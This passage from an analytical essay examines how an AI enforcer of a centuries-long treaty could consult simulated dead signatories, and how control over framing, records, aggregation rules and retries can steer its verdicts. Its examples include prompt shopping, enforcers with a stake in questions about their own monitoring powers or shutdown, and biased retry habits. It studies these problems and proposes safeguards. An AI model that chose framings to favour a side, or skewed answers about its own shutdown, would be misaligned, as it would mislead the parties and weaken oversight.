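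Critics reply that Sobel asks too much, because people compare careers and cities reasonably well without living every alternative. This is a fair defence of rough comparisons, but it helps less in a close dispute, where a small difference in how the informed self weighs her memories could change the verdict.

Rosati's objections, as Norlin describes them, concern which version of a person gives the answer. The first is that the actual person may have no reason to care what her advisor, another version of herself, wants. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how the person's blunt remarks hurt her friends, but if the actual person has no empathy, advice based on it may not move her. Rosati also doubts that any single advisor could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, since each requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor flexible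 enough to appreciate both might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove that such an advisor is impossible, and that Rosati's objections apply only to theories that require complete information. A theory based on what a person would want if she knew as much as she could might avoid these objections. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the full-information view by counting a person's ideals as part of her present motivation. Someone who lacks empathy but wishes she had it would then have a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic advisor.

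Neither reply helps when the choice itself changes what the person wants. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who would prefer to be single if he married and to be married if he stayed single, so either version of him would recommend the other life. Decisions about treaties can also change what a government wants. It might come to value the trade if it opened its border, or its independence if it kept the border closed.

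An enforcer would face these problems as soon as it briefed a simulated signatory. The order of the information in the briefing could affect the answer. A longer briefing on modern tourism would fill more of the gaps in an 1858 negotiator's knowledge, but it would also make him less like the man who signed.

### Looking for the right framing

One response is that one of the framings is right, so the enforcer should find it and ignore the rest. The natural candidate is the framing the signatories would endorse, because that choice relies on their standards instead of the enforcer's.

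If the enforcer asks the signatories directly while they are alive, they may disagree with each other or be torn. For example, someone may want to decide with a cool head but also think that a person who feels nothing about a massacre has not understood it. Signatories could also make mistakes. One might endorse a briefing that leaves out new evidence, but would regret it if she knew what the evidence was.

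Choosing the framing that people would endorse if they were better informed doesn't solve the problem, because the enforcer still has to decide how to inform them, which was the original question. It is also not enough that a person approves of the framing that shaped her views. If a one-sided briefing turns a simulated negotiator into a convinced supporter of free trade, she will probably look back on it as the moment she understood the issue. An equally one-sided briefing against free trade could win the same approval.

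Averaging over many framings does not avoid the choice, since someone has to decide how much each one counts. If p(f) is the probability of an answer under framing f, and w(f) is the weight of that framing, with the weights adding up to 1, the average is

p̄ = Σ w(f) · p(f)

The philosophers choose the gamble 55.5% of the time if the two wordings are weighted equally. If the wording about lives saved gets more than about 62% of the weight, the majority switches to the certain outcome. The philosophers' answers don't show which weights are correct.

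A more modest version of this response is better supported. People on opposite sides of a dispute can often agree that some framings are bad, such as those that contain a falsehood or mention only one side's reasons. In the Japanese study of resuscitation, when the doctor mentioned only one consideration, people's answers depended heavily on which one it was. When the doctor mentioned both, the order hardly mattered. Giving both sides therefore removed most of the opportunity for manipulation. But someone still had to choose which two considerations to mention, and a third might have changed people's answers again.

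### Keeping only the answers that hold under every framing

The enforcer could instead count an answer only if it stays the same no matter how one asks. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is an early and ambitious version of this idea. In it, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

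He describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means that it could come out several ways, perhaps depending on chance. Muddle means that a person contradicts himself, like someone who would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

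Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. But it might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the time he finished the essay, he considered these rules about agreement optional, because building them in from the start could make later improvements too hard.

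This caution suits an AI that is deciding whether to remake the world, since doing nothing is usually an option, but an enforcer often has no neutral way to abstain. While it leaves the question of tourist boats open, the boats either sail or they don't, so one country gets what it wanted. It is also hard to separate preventing an outcome from bringing one about, because keeping tourists off the river for Nicaragua's sake takes a use of the river away from Costa Rica. The party that benefits from delay therefore has a reason to look for a wording that breaks the agreement, and as with the contract disputes, it needs to find only one.

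Discarding unstable answers can also change the result. Suppose the wording about deaths moves some philosophers towards the gamble and none away from it. Then 32% would choose the gamble under both wordings, 21% would choose the certain outcome under both, and 47% would switch. Among those who wouldn't switch, 60% would favour the gamble, even though 68% of all the philosophers rejected it when the question was about saving lives.

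Real ratings show the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful than less consistent ones did. In 18.6% of cases, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful. Part of the gap in ratings may arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, a rule that rewards stability would give extra weight to people who make few distinctions, just as it would favor negotiators who refuse every concession over those who weigh each one.

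A person can also give stable answers without having understood the question as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of some raters taking "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both groups could be consistent while answering different questions.

Agreement across framings is more useful for ruling outcomes out. The negotiators of 1858 would probably not have forbidden villagers to take a boat to the doctor, however fairly the question was framed. People whose considered views differ on many things may still reject the same few outcomes. An enforcer could rely on such agreement with some confidence, though it would settle the easy cases and leave many of the disputed ones open.

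### Agreeing on how to ask

If people partly construct their answers when asked, they may have no answer to an unforeseen question until someone puts it in a particular way. A living signatory facing a new situation would have to make up her mind, and her circumstances would affect her decision. A simulation can predict what she would decide in a given set of circumstances, but whoever chooses those circumstances makes part of the decision. On this view, the signatories have as much claim to approve the method of asking as they have to approve the terms of the agreement.

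Two friends who can't agree on a restaurant may toss a coin. The toss doesn't reveal where they really wanted to eat, but both have a reason to accept the result because they agreed to the toss. Signatories could similarly agree on how to put future questions to their simulations, and write that into the agreement. The enforcer would then not have to claim that its wording revealed a hidden preference. But it would have to make clear that its verdict binds the signatories because they accepted the procedure, even if they would have chosen differently under another fair wording.

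Consent to a procedure can also depend on framing. The patients with advanced cancer often left a box ticked because someone had ticked it for them, and signatories may accept a standard clause in the same way. But conditions are better at signing than in a later dispute, because the signatories are alive and can question the wording, each side has advisers looking for traps, and nobody yet knows which party a given phrasing will favour. This removes some of the strongest motives for a biased choice, though the choice may still be a poor one.

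The choice of starting point may also affect the result. Yudkowsky wanted his process to be able to rewrite itself once it had worked out what people would prefer, but he accepted that programmers must first choose a version that works. As he put it, "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought different starting points might lead to different final versions, each the best by its own standards. This did not trouble him much, provided people were happy with where they ended up. Rivals who sign a treaty have more reason to worry, because the final version may favour one of them.

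The signatories' consent to a procedure is a weaker reason for binding people who did not consent themselves. The Costa Rican villagers did not negotiate the treaty of 1858, and nearly everyone who lives under a very long agreement will be born after its procedure is fixed. The signatories can accept the risk that the wording of a question will produce an answer they would have disliked. It is harder to see why their great-grandchildren should be bound by that answer, especially if the procedure gives them no way to object.

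## Who controls the framing when an AI enforces an agreement

Even with a procedure for questioning simulated signatories, the person who carries it out can shape what the dead appear to want. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona in May 2025, one person had almost complete control over this.

Gabriel Horcasitas killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage shooting at a red light in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. American courts let victims, or the relatives of victims who have died, describe the effects of a crime before sentencing. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her statement. As Kim reported in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025), she did not forgive Horcasitas but felt sure that her brother would have. So she wrote a script for him, and her husband and his business partner used AI tools to make a video of Pelkey's likeness speaking it.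 The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and said it believed in forgiveness.

Wales wrote every word, and software generated Pelkey's face and voice. Because no model predicted what Pelkey would have said, the case is no evidence about how accurate simulations are, but it is good evidence of how people react when a prediction about someone seems to be spoken by that person.

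Wales seems to have tried to be faithful. According to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, she thought it important not to make her brother express her own feelings. She told Newsday (2025) that nearly 50 letters from family and friends echoed the video's message. But Wales collected those letters herself, so she both wrote the script and gathered much of the evidence supporting it. There is no sign that she left anything out, though a less scrupulous relative could have.

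Although Chris Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum sentence, Judge Todd Lang told them they had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it". He also said that he loved the AI, that Pelkey's forgiveness felt genuine, and that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. By saying "as you saw it", Lang treated the script as the family's opinion, but in his other remarks he treated it as Pelkey's.

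Lang then imposed 10.5 years. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026), and 10.5 was the most the law allowed in this case. The ABA Journal had put the gap at one year, which would make the prosecutors' request nine and a half. The message of forgiveness may have led to a longer sentence by making Pelkey's death seem a greater loss, or Lang may have chosen 10.5 years for other reasons. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway him, but she had only one attempt and could not know which way the video would sway him, whereas someone querying a model could try ten scripts and keep the most effective one.

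On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges wrote that the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", as quoted in CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The state and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), but this did not persuade the court. The lawyer Evan Brown explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026) that disclosing that the video was artificial did not solve the problem, because it still presented Wales's words as the victim's. The court could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it did.

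Prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026). Pelkey's sister, Wales, told Gault that if the ruling stands, she is prepared to read the same script aloud to the same judge. The judge would then hear the same prediction about Pelkey, but it would clearly be hers. An enforcer that announces what the signatories "would have wanted" is more like the video, because it presents the result of somebody's query as the view of people who never answered it.

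### The points of control

Wales decided to have a simulation of her brother speak, wrote its words and gathered the letters. When an AI enforces an agreement, several people and programs could share control over such choices.

In a hypothetical case, two rival alliances agree to share the output of a ring of solar power stations in orbit. Their 400 delegates leave behind interviews, letters and voting records. Under the agreement, any new use of the energy needs the approval of at least 60% of the simulated delegates. Eighty years later, when the delegates are dead, one alliance proposes a share for digital minds, which the delegates never discussed. Digital minds are software that thinks, and perhaps feels, much as people do.

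The enforcer will probably write the question, using a template that its developer wrote long before. A developer with ties to one alliance could give it a small advantage in every later dispute by choosing a template that makes approval slightly more likely. The enforcer may also have something to gain when the question is about its own powers, such as whether the delegates would have let it monitor private communications or let anyone shut it down.

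People can also influence a simulation through the record it draws on, which is harder to notice. An archivist may be able to keep a search program from finding a delegate's speech by filing it under "energy" instead of "rights", without forging or destroying anything. Heirs who own private letters can release only the ones that support their side. Delegates could distort the record too. A delegate who knows that a machine will use her interviews to predict when she would compromise has a reason to sound less willing to compromise than she is, because her alliance would then get better terms from her simulation than it could have got from her.

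The description of the new facts may matter most in this dispute, because the delegates knew nothing about digital minds. Both the alliance making the proposal and its rival will want to write it. Arbel and Hoffman's contract study suggested how valuable a slanted description could be. Forethought suggests that some copies of the original AI could advise on how to inform the others. This takes the job away from the parties, but someone still has to write a briefing for the advising copies.

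If another AI writes the description, it can be hard to tell where the facts came from. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026) describes an Arizona court that met this problem that year. A state trooper had arrested a man for drunk driving and filed a report written with the help of an AI tool. The report included a note that all the facts came from the trooper's account, but that account was not attached. The court commissioner could not tell how much of the narrative the software had written, so he could not find probable cause and released the man. An enforcer that accepted an AI-written summary of the digital minds' situation would have the same difficulty, even if nobody had meant to mislead it.

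The developer first chooses the model, and whoever maintains the system can change it later. A maintenance company could recommend an upgrade to win a profitable contract. It could also test the candidate models on a pending dispute and recommend one that favours its client. Never replacing the original model would prevent this, but would make the first developer's choice permanent.

The enforcer also needs an aggregation rule, which turns many simulated answers into one verdict. Suppose 70% of the larger alliance's 300 delegates approve a proposal, compared with 40% of the smaller alliance's 100. The proposal passes with 62.5% if all 400 delegates are counted together, but fails with 55% if each alliance gets equal weight. If the agreement does not specify a method, the larger alliance's heirs will argue for the first and the smaller alliance's for the second.

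Forethought proposes a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, to remove effectively random changes in their values. But if the systems all read the same slanted briefing, a large majority could make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Finally, someone decides whether and when to ask. Forethought's plan reserves fresh copies of the original AI for novel or high-stakes questions, but something has to recognise which questions qualify. If the enforcer classifies digital minds as just another industrial customer, it will never consult the delegates. The side that prefers the ordinary rule will then get its way, and the other side will have no query to object to. A party could also divide a large request into small ones. The delegates might refuse to give digital minds a tenth of the energy but agree to a hundredth, and then to another hundredth that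 looks much like the first.

Forethought also considers questions that the AI systems cannot agree on. A cautious institution could keep its systems from considering such questions and settle for an imperfect but tolerable answer. This might be sensible if thinking about a question could change the enforcer's values. But it also gives considerable power to whoever labels a question unsafe to consider, because the tolerable answer will usually suit one side better than the other.

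### Eight framings of one question

Suppose the alliances' dispute involves just three choices, each with two options. The numbers are invented too. With the least favourable options, 38% of the simulated delegates approve of giving energy to digital minds. Asking whether they would "allow" it instead of "support" it adds 6 percentage points. Drawing on their letters about welcoming newcomers instead of their speeches about energy security adds 9. Calling digital minds "people" instead of "programs" adds 14. If the effects simply add up, there are eight possible results:

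| Writings used | Digital minds called | "Support" | "Allow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches on energy | Programs | 38% | 44% |
| Letters on newcomers | Programs | 47% | 53% |
| Speeches on energy | People | 52% | 58% |
| Letters on newcomers | People | 61% | 67% |

The eight results average 52.5%. Only two of them, 61% and 67%, reach the 60% threshold, so someone who picked one framing at random would have a 25% chance of getting approval.

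Now suppose that the alliance in favour tries three different framings, chosen at random, and reports the best result. It fails only if all three are among the six that fall short. The chance that the first one falls short is 6/8. Five of the remaining seven also fall short, and then four of the remaining six, so the chance of at least one approval is

1 − (6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6) = 1 − 120/336 ≈ 0.64

Only two of the eight framings lead to approval. Trying three different framings instead of one raises the chance of getting an approval from 25% to 64%, although nothing about the delegates has changed, and trying seven guarantees it. The alliance that opposes the proposal has an easier task, with a 75% chance of a refusal from one framing and a guaranteed refusal from three.

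The three choices also differ in how much power they give the person making them. Whoever decides what to call digital minds can block the proposal by choosing "programs", whatever the other two choices are. Choosing "people" raises the chance of approval to 50% if the other two choices are random. The person who selects the writings has the same power. But choosing between "support" and "allow" never changes the verdict, because both results fall on the same side of 60% in every row of the table. An inspector who tested the enforcer only by rewording its question would wrongly conclude that framing made no difference.

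That depends on the threshold. If the agreement required only 50%, five of the eight framings would lead to approval, and the choice between "support" and "allow" would decide the outcome in the second row. So the people who negotiate the threshold also decide, probably without knowing it, which later choices will matter.

Averaging all eight results would lead to a refusal, and so would following the majority of the framings. But someone could manipulate the average by changing the list of framings, even though either rule looks safer than trusting one query. The alliance in favour could add nine slight variations on the most favourable framing, each of which might look reasonable by itself. If each also produced 67%, the average would rise to 60.2% and the proposal would pass.

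Real framing effects rarely add up so neatly, and one framing choice may strengthen or cancel another. But the sizes are plausible, since a different form changed real people's choices by almost 19 points in the British survey on end-of-life care.

A more serious problem is that "people" and "programs" may not be two framings of the same question. If the agreement reserves the energy for people, the alliances' main dispute may be whether digital minds are people. Averaging the two versions would then produce a compromise on that dispute while appearing only to correct for wording.

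### Deliberate selection and honest defaults

A party that tries three framings and hides two of them is prompt shopping, as a lawyer might in an insurance dispute. An honest enforcer might ask only once and still get a result that depends just as much on the framing. Suppose its technical manuals call digital minds "programs", so it uses that word when it asks. Nobody chose the word to affect the dispute, but with that wording every result the enforcer can get is between 38% and 53%, and the proposal always fails.

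The harm builds up when the enforcer uses the same word in many disputes. For example, an enforcer might judge 1,000 proposals about digital minds, with average approval under the two names spread evenly between 30% and 90%. Always using "programs" would lower each result by 7 points, half of the 14-point gap. This would turn an approval into a refusal whenever the average is between 60% and 67%, which is about 117 cases, and all of these mistakes would go against digital minds. If the enforcer chose the name at random each time, it would still make about 117 mistakes, but around half would be wrongful refusals and half wrongful approvals.

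An honest enforcer can also select results without meaning to. Suppose it believes, based on everything it has read, that the delegates were generous. If a query returns a refusal, it suspects a badly written prompt, rewrites it and tries again, up to three tries in all. If a query returns an approval, it sees nothing to correct and stops. Because its belief leads it to check only the refusals, its chance of approving the proposal is 64%, the same as for the alliance that was trying to cheat.

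Wales's case shows why intentions are hard to use as a test, because she wanted both to influence the judge and to represent her brother truthfully. For an enforcer, the distinction between deliberate and default framing matters more for detection. If a party tried several prompts and picked the best result, the discarded attempts may be available as evidence if anyone kept them, and the party that gained is an obvious suspect. When the framing is an unexamined default, there is only one ordinary query and nobody to suspect. Penalties may discourage deliberate manipulation, but they do little about a habit that nobody has noticed.

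Parties are likely to choose a framing deliberately mainly in close disputes with a lot at stake, where the other side is also most alert. A default framing applies to every ruling, including thousands of small ones that nobody would bother to manipulate, so it could easily do more damage in an agreement meant to last for centuries.

### What human judges and trustees do already

People have always had to frame questions about what the dead would have wanted. The trustee of a charitable fund may have to decide whether its founder, who gave money for "the relief of the lame", would have paid for research into spinal injuries. The trustee chooses which of the founder's letters to read and how to describe modern medicine to herself. A judge interpreting an old treaty makes similar choices. If we accept this from trustees and judges, it seems unfair to reject an AI enforcer because someone has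 to frame its questions.

The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy made a related argument for the Pelkey video in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025). Relatives already speak for dead victims, and appellate courts have approved photo montages and videos at sentencing, so on this view an AI likeness only takes an accepted practice a little further. The appeals court partly agreed. It objected to the video's use of words Pelkey had never spoken, but not to the real footage of him.

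The comparison with humans is a good answer to anyone who wants a method free of framing, because no such method exists. An AI enforcer might even do better than a human trustee in some respects, since it would have no career to protect and no friends among the parties. Forethought also points out that humans nearly always have other desires, such as survival and status, while developers might be able to design an AI to pursue its assigned goal more single-mindedly.

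But asking a human again is slow and expensive. Horcasitas waited almost 17 months for a ruling that entitled him to a new sentencing hearing, and the judge who conducts it will probably remember the video. A party with access to the enforcer's model, however, could test thousands of framings in an afternoon. Forethought recommends using fresh copies of the model because they have had no chance to drift from the original values, but a fresh copy also has no memory of earlier queries, so it cannot detect that someone has asked the same question many times.

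Secrecy is a less clear-cut difference between an AI enforcer and a judge, because it depends on who can read the enforcer's logs. In court, each side usually hears how the other describes the dispute and can object, and the judge gives reasons. These safeguards did not work well at the Pelkey hearing, where the defence did not object to the video and prosecutors had not known what form the family's statement would take. Still, the video and the judge's remarks were on the record, so the appeals court could examine both. An enforcer that runs its queries internally might publish only a verdict, but it can store every prompt, whereas a judge's private thoughts leave no record.

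The way people frame questions also changes over time. Judges retire, their successors disagree with them, and critics may persuade a court that it has been asking the wrong question. This makes human rulings less predictable, which is one reason the alliances might prefer a machine. But a stored model that returns to its original state before every case would still repeat any unfortunate default framing after five hundred years. Criticism in one case would not affect the next unless someone changed the model's briefing.

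The framing an AI enforcer uses could also affect more people than one judge's reaction. If Lang was too impressed by an AI likeness, the direct result was one unfair sentence. Another judge might have reacted differently, and across many judges some of these tendencies cancel out. A single enforcer could apply one developer's template to every dispute between the alliances, affecting everyone who lives under the agreement.

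Horcasitas could also appeal to a higher court. But if the alliances have given their enforcer enough military power to overrule them both, the side that loses a ruling cannot force it to rerun the question with different wording.

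## Safeguards against a chosen framing

The losing side could not force the enforcer to ask again, so the alliances would have to write any protection into the agreement before signing it. They could, for example, forbid the enforcer from ever relying on a single wording.

### Averaging over many framings

An average over 50 wordings is harder to manipulate than one answer, but it can make weak evidence look strong. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* shows this with simulated shoppers, who each read a sentence in which a customer asks for sneakers, then answered yes or no to whether the product interested them too. The researchers split 50 paraphrases of the sentence in half and tested whether the shoppers preferred one half to the other. Both halves describe the same product, so any preference is a false finding.

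A standard method, the sign test, counts how many shoppers lean each way and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. It should find a false preference 5% of the time. With 50 shoppers, it found one roughly 50% to 70% of the time in most of the ten models. The researchers explain this with a simple model of a shopper's answer:

logit(pᵢⱼ) = logit(pᵢ) + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is shopper i's underlying chance of answering yes, and pᵢⱼ is the chance after reading paraphrase j. The logit converts a probability into log-odds, so that effects can be added. The paraphrase shifts every shopper's log-odds by uⱼ and shopper i's by a further εᵢⱼ. The sign test leaves out uⱼ and assumes that the 50 shoppers' responses are independent. If the word "trainers" puts them all off slightly, the responses are closer to one observation repeated 50 times, and adding more shoppers only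 makes the wrong result look more statistically significant.

The researchers' alternative treats each paraphrase as the unit of evidence. For each paraphrase j, it averages the difference between the two messages over all the shoppers, which gives dⱼ, and then averages over the M paraphrases:

T = (1/M) · Σ dⱼ

It then flips the sign of each dⱼ at random, many times, and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If that rarely happens, the wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This test found a false preference at most 8% of the time in every setting. With five paraphrases, there are only 32 patterns of signs, and two of them always give an average as far from zero as the real one, so the exact proportion can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. An enforcer would need at least six paraphrases to meet the usual 5% standard, however many delegates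 it simulated.

Suppose 224 of 400 simulated delegates prefer one inspection plan and 176 prefer another. If each delegate chose independently and was equally likely to prefer either plan, a gap this large would occur less than 2% of the time. But if they all read the same few paraphrases, the choice of a single word could have caused the gap.

The test can't determine which paraphrases belong in the set. The researchers let the surveyor decide what counts as equivalent, and that judgment can be loose. Their own list, which a language model wrote and checked, includes both a customer who wants running shoes and one who wants to add sneakers to a collection. In the eight-framing example, keeping only the four framings that call digital minds "people" raises the average from 52.5% to 59.5%. If someone then drops the lowest of the four as badly worded, the average rises to 62% and the proposal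 passes.

A set of prompts can also look varied while testing very little. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) compare several kinds of change in *QSTN*, which introduces software for varying questionnaires automatically. Swapping letters within a word left Llama-3.3-70B's distribution of answers unchanged on 76% of questions, but reversing the options left it unchanged on only 50%. An enforcer that padded its set with misspellings would therefore appear steadier than it is.

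### Fixing the procedure at signing

The alliances could instead fix the whole procedure on the day they sign, when nobody knows which disputes will arise. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. The practice spread in psychology after researchers tried to replicate many published studies. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This may be because preregistration stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the result they want, but careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

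The paper proposes a template for AI experiments that could be used in an agreement almost unchanged. Under it, researchers state the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limit on retries and how they will handle refused or garbled answers. The limit on retries would stop the honest enforcer that rewrites its question only after a refusal. Researchers also disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. That disclosure would also matter when an agreement is signed, because an alliance could test a hundred templates on thousands of imagined disputes and propose the one that favours it most often.

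A fixed procedure can go wrong sooner than expected. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area. In July 2026, the researchers registered predictions for 22 questions new to that year's survey. Within months, they had to depart from their plan in four ways. The survey dropped a question that one of their tests depended on. Their code had also discarded valid answers to four questions, and counting those answers reversed the conclusion about whether the simulation could predict which questions divide employed from unemployed people. The researchers reported both versions. In a dispute between alliances, the side that gained from such an error would insist that everyone had agreed to the code as written.

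The template's wording will become obsolete over decades. Suppose it asks whether the delegates would allow "a new industrial or household use" of the energy. Digital minds could count as either, so whoever fills in the template chooses the category. Replacing the model causes a similar problem, because a procedure that works well for one model may work poorly for the next. Kreutner and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B matched groups' real answers best when it saw all the questions at once. Phi-4-mini did best when it saw them one after another in the same conversation, and Gemma 3 4B did best when each question had its own conversation.

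The agreement therefore needs a rule for amendments. The rule could require both alliances to consent, apply new wording only to disputes that begin after the change, and make the enforcer publish how the change would have affected past verdicts. But each side could use the published effects to see what it might lose, and the alliance that benefits from an obsolete word could refuse to replace it.

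### Testing on living signatories

While the delegates are alive, the alliances can test whether the simulation resembles them by asking questions whose answers the enforcer has not seen. Neither averaging nor a fixed procedure tests this. Giving each delegate one of several framings at random would show how much the wording changes real delegates' answers, and therefore how much of the simulation's reaction to wording is an artefact. With 200 delegates per framing, the difference between two groups on a single question has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the alliances would have to combine the results of many questions.

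The enforcer can then correct the simulation against the real answers. In the simplest version,

corrected estimate = simulated average for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) for the people tested

Suppose the simulation predicts that 61% of all 400 delegates approve of a proposal. For a random sample of 100 of them, it predicts 58%, but only 48% actually approve. Subtracting this 10-point error from 61% gives an estimate of 51%. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds that even a small number of human answers can reduce a simulation's bias in this way.

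The method works because people answer the question at issue and supply most of the information. Jessica Hullman reports in *Validating language models as study participants* that such corrections have increased the effective size of human samples by at most about 15%, even when simulated answers far outnumbered real ones. So the answers of 100 delegates would be worth those of about 115 at most. Once the delegates have died, the enforcer can only reuse a correction that it learned from other questions.

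This is risky because a simulation may do well on familiar questions for reasons that don't apply to new ones. Six further questions in the Baltimore survey had appeared in identical form the year before, and the simulated residents matched the real distribution on all six only by repeating the answers in their prompts. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the model on new scenarios.

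How two simulations compare can also depend on the questions used to test them. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 with a simulation fitted to existing surveys. The two were equally accurate on opinion questions from those families of surveys, but on new questions the fitted simulation's error was 41% larger than Claude's. Alliances that chose between them by their scores on recorded answers would have had no reason to prefer the one that was more accurate on new questions.

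The Baltimore results on new questions were more encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1's average answer was within 0.10 of the real one on 14 of the 22 questions, and it did no worse on the questions that no earlier survey had asked. Its largest errors tended to involve particular local or personal circumstances. For example, 85% of the simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of the real ones. The dispute over digital minds depends on circumstances that none of the delegates knew, so success on ordinary new questions is only modestly reassuring.

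A simulation can also be accurate overall but wrong about one side. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the simulated figure for Donald Trump's approval was off by about 4 points overall, but by more than 10 within subgroups. Chen and colleagues calculated that a marketing team relying on their simulated respondents would have targeted the wrong group in half of the US cases and most of the international ones. If a simulation were right about 90% of the 400 delegates, but all 40 of its mistakes counted refusals in the smaller alliance of 100 as approvals, it would overstate approval in that alliance by 40 points.

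One partial remedy is to define the range of questions in advance. The delegates could list 1,000 possible disputes and answer a random 100 of them. The enforcer could then estimate its accuracy on the other 900, with a margin of error, even if the model had memorised some of the list. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes researchers doing this with scenarios they generated by varying a task's details. But the estimate applies only to disputes like those on the list, and the enforcer will most need predictions for disputes nobody thought to include. The delegates also have the same reason to sound stubborn in these tests as in their interviews, and a correction based on insincere answers would make the simulation worse.

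### Letting each side submit its own framing

The agreement could let each alliance submit its own description of digital minds, along with a wording and the writings it considers relevant, instead of looking for a neutral description. The enforcer would have to run both framings and publish the full range of results. In the eight-framing example, one alliance would submit the framing that gives 67% and the other the one that gives 38%, so everyone could see that the verdict depends on the framing. A range of 64% to 81% would be reassuring, more so than the same range from randomly chosen prompts, because a party with a strong incentive to find a failing framing would have looked for one and not found it.

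When the range crosses the threshold, someone still has to judge which framing is fairer. The closest evidence on how well this might work comes from research on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a person or a weaker AI. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help.

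AI judges, which an enforcer would probably use, benefited less reliably. Among the five commercial models that judged without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The study also gives reason to doubt Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's suggestion that copies of an AI with different briefings should discuss the result. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to discuss until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed several models. An enforcer should therefore record each copy's answer before any discussion, and preferably use more than one model.

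In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. Adding a critic improved the judging in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of reply made no measurable difference. One round of objections may therefore be enough for the alliances too, provided the enforcer can check them. The enforcer can check whether a description leaves out a clause of the agreement, but it has no comparable way to check whether "people" is a fairer word than "programs".

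A debate's format can favour one side when a question has no agreed answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with another model as judge. When they took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second. The debaters were also more persuasive when they defended positions they had favoured before the debate. The alliances should therefore submit their framings simultaneously, and each should be free to choose the model that argues for it. If both had to use the enforcer's model, it would argue more persuasively for the side it already agreed with.

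The procedure also leaves out anyone who is not a party to the agreement, including the digital minds. They have the most at stake in this dispute, but they have no right to submit a description of themselves.

### Abstaining when the verdict flips

If different framings produce different verdicts, the enforcer could admit that it doesn't know what the delegates would have wanted and apply a fallback rule from the agreement. This would at least avoid presenting one party's framing as the delegates' will.

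The enforcer should not rely on simulated delegates to admit that they have no view. In the Baltimore study, 4% of the simulated residents said they knew nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood, compared with 56% of the real ones. Comparing answers across framings is more reliable, but requiring them all to agree leaves many questions undecided. Before their 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues discarded 155 of 300 questions because at least one of four models changed its answer after a paraphrase. An enforcer that used GPT-4 and required unanimity would likewise have abstained in nearly all of the insurance disputes, though accepting the answer given under a clear majority of phrasings would have settled most of them.

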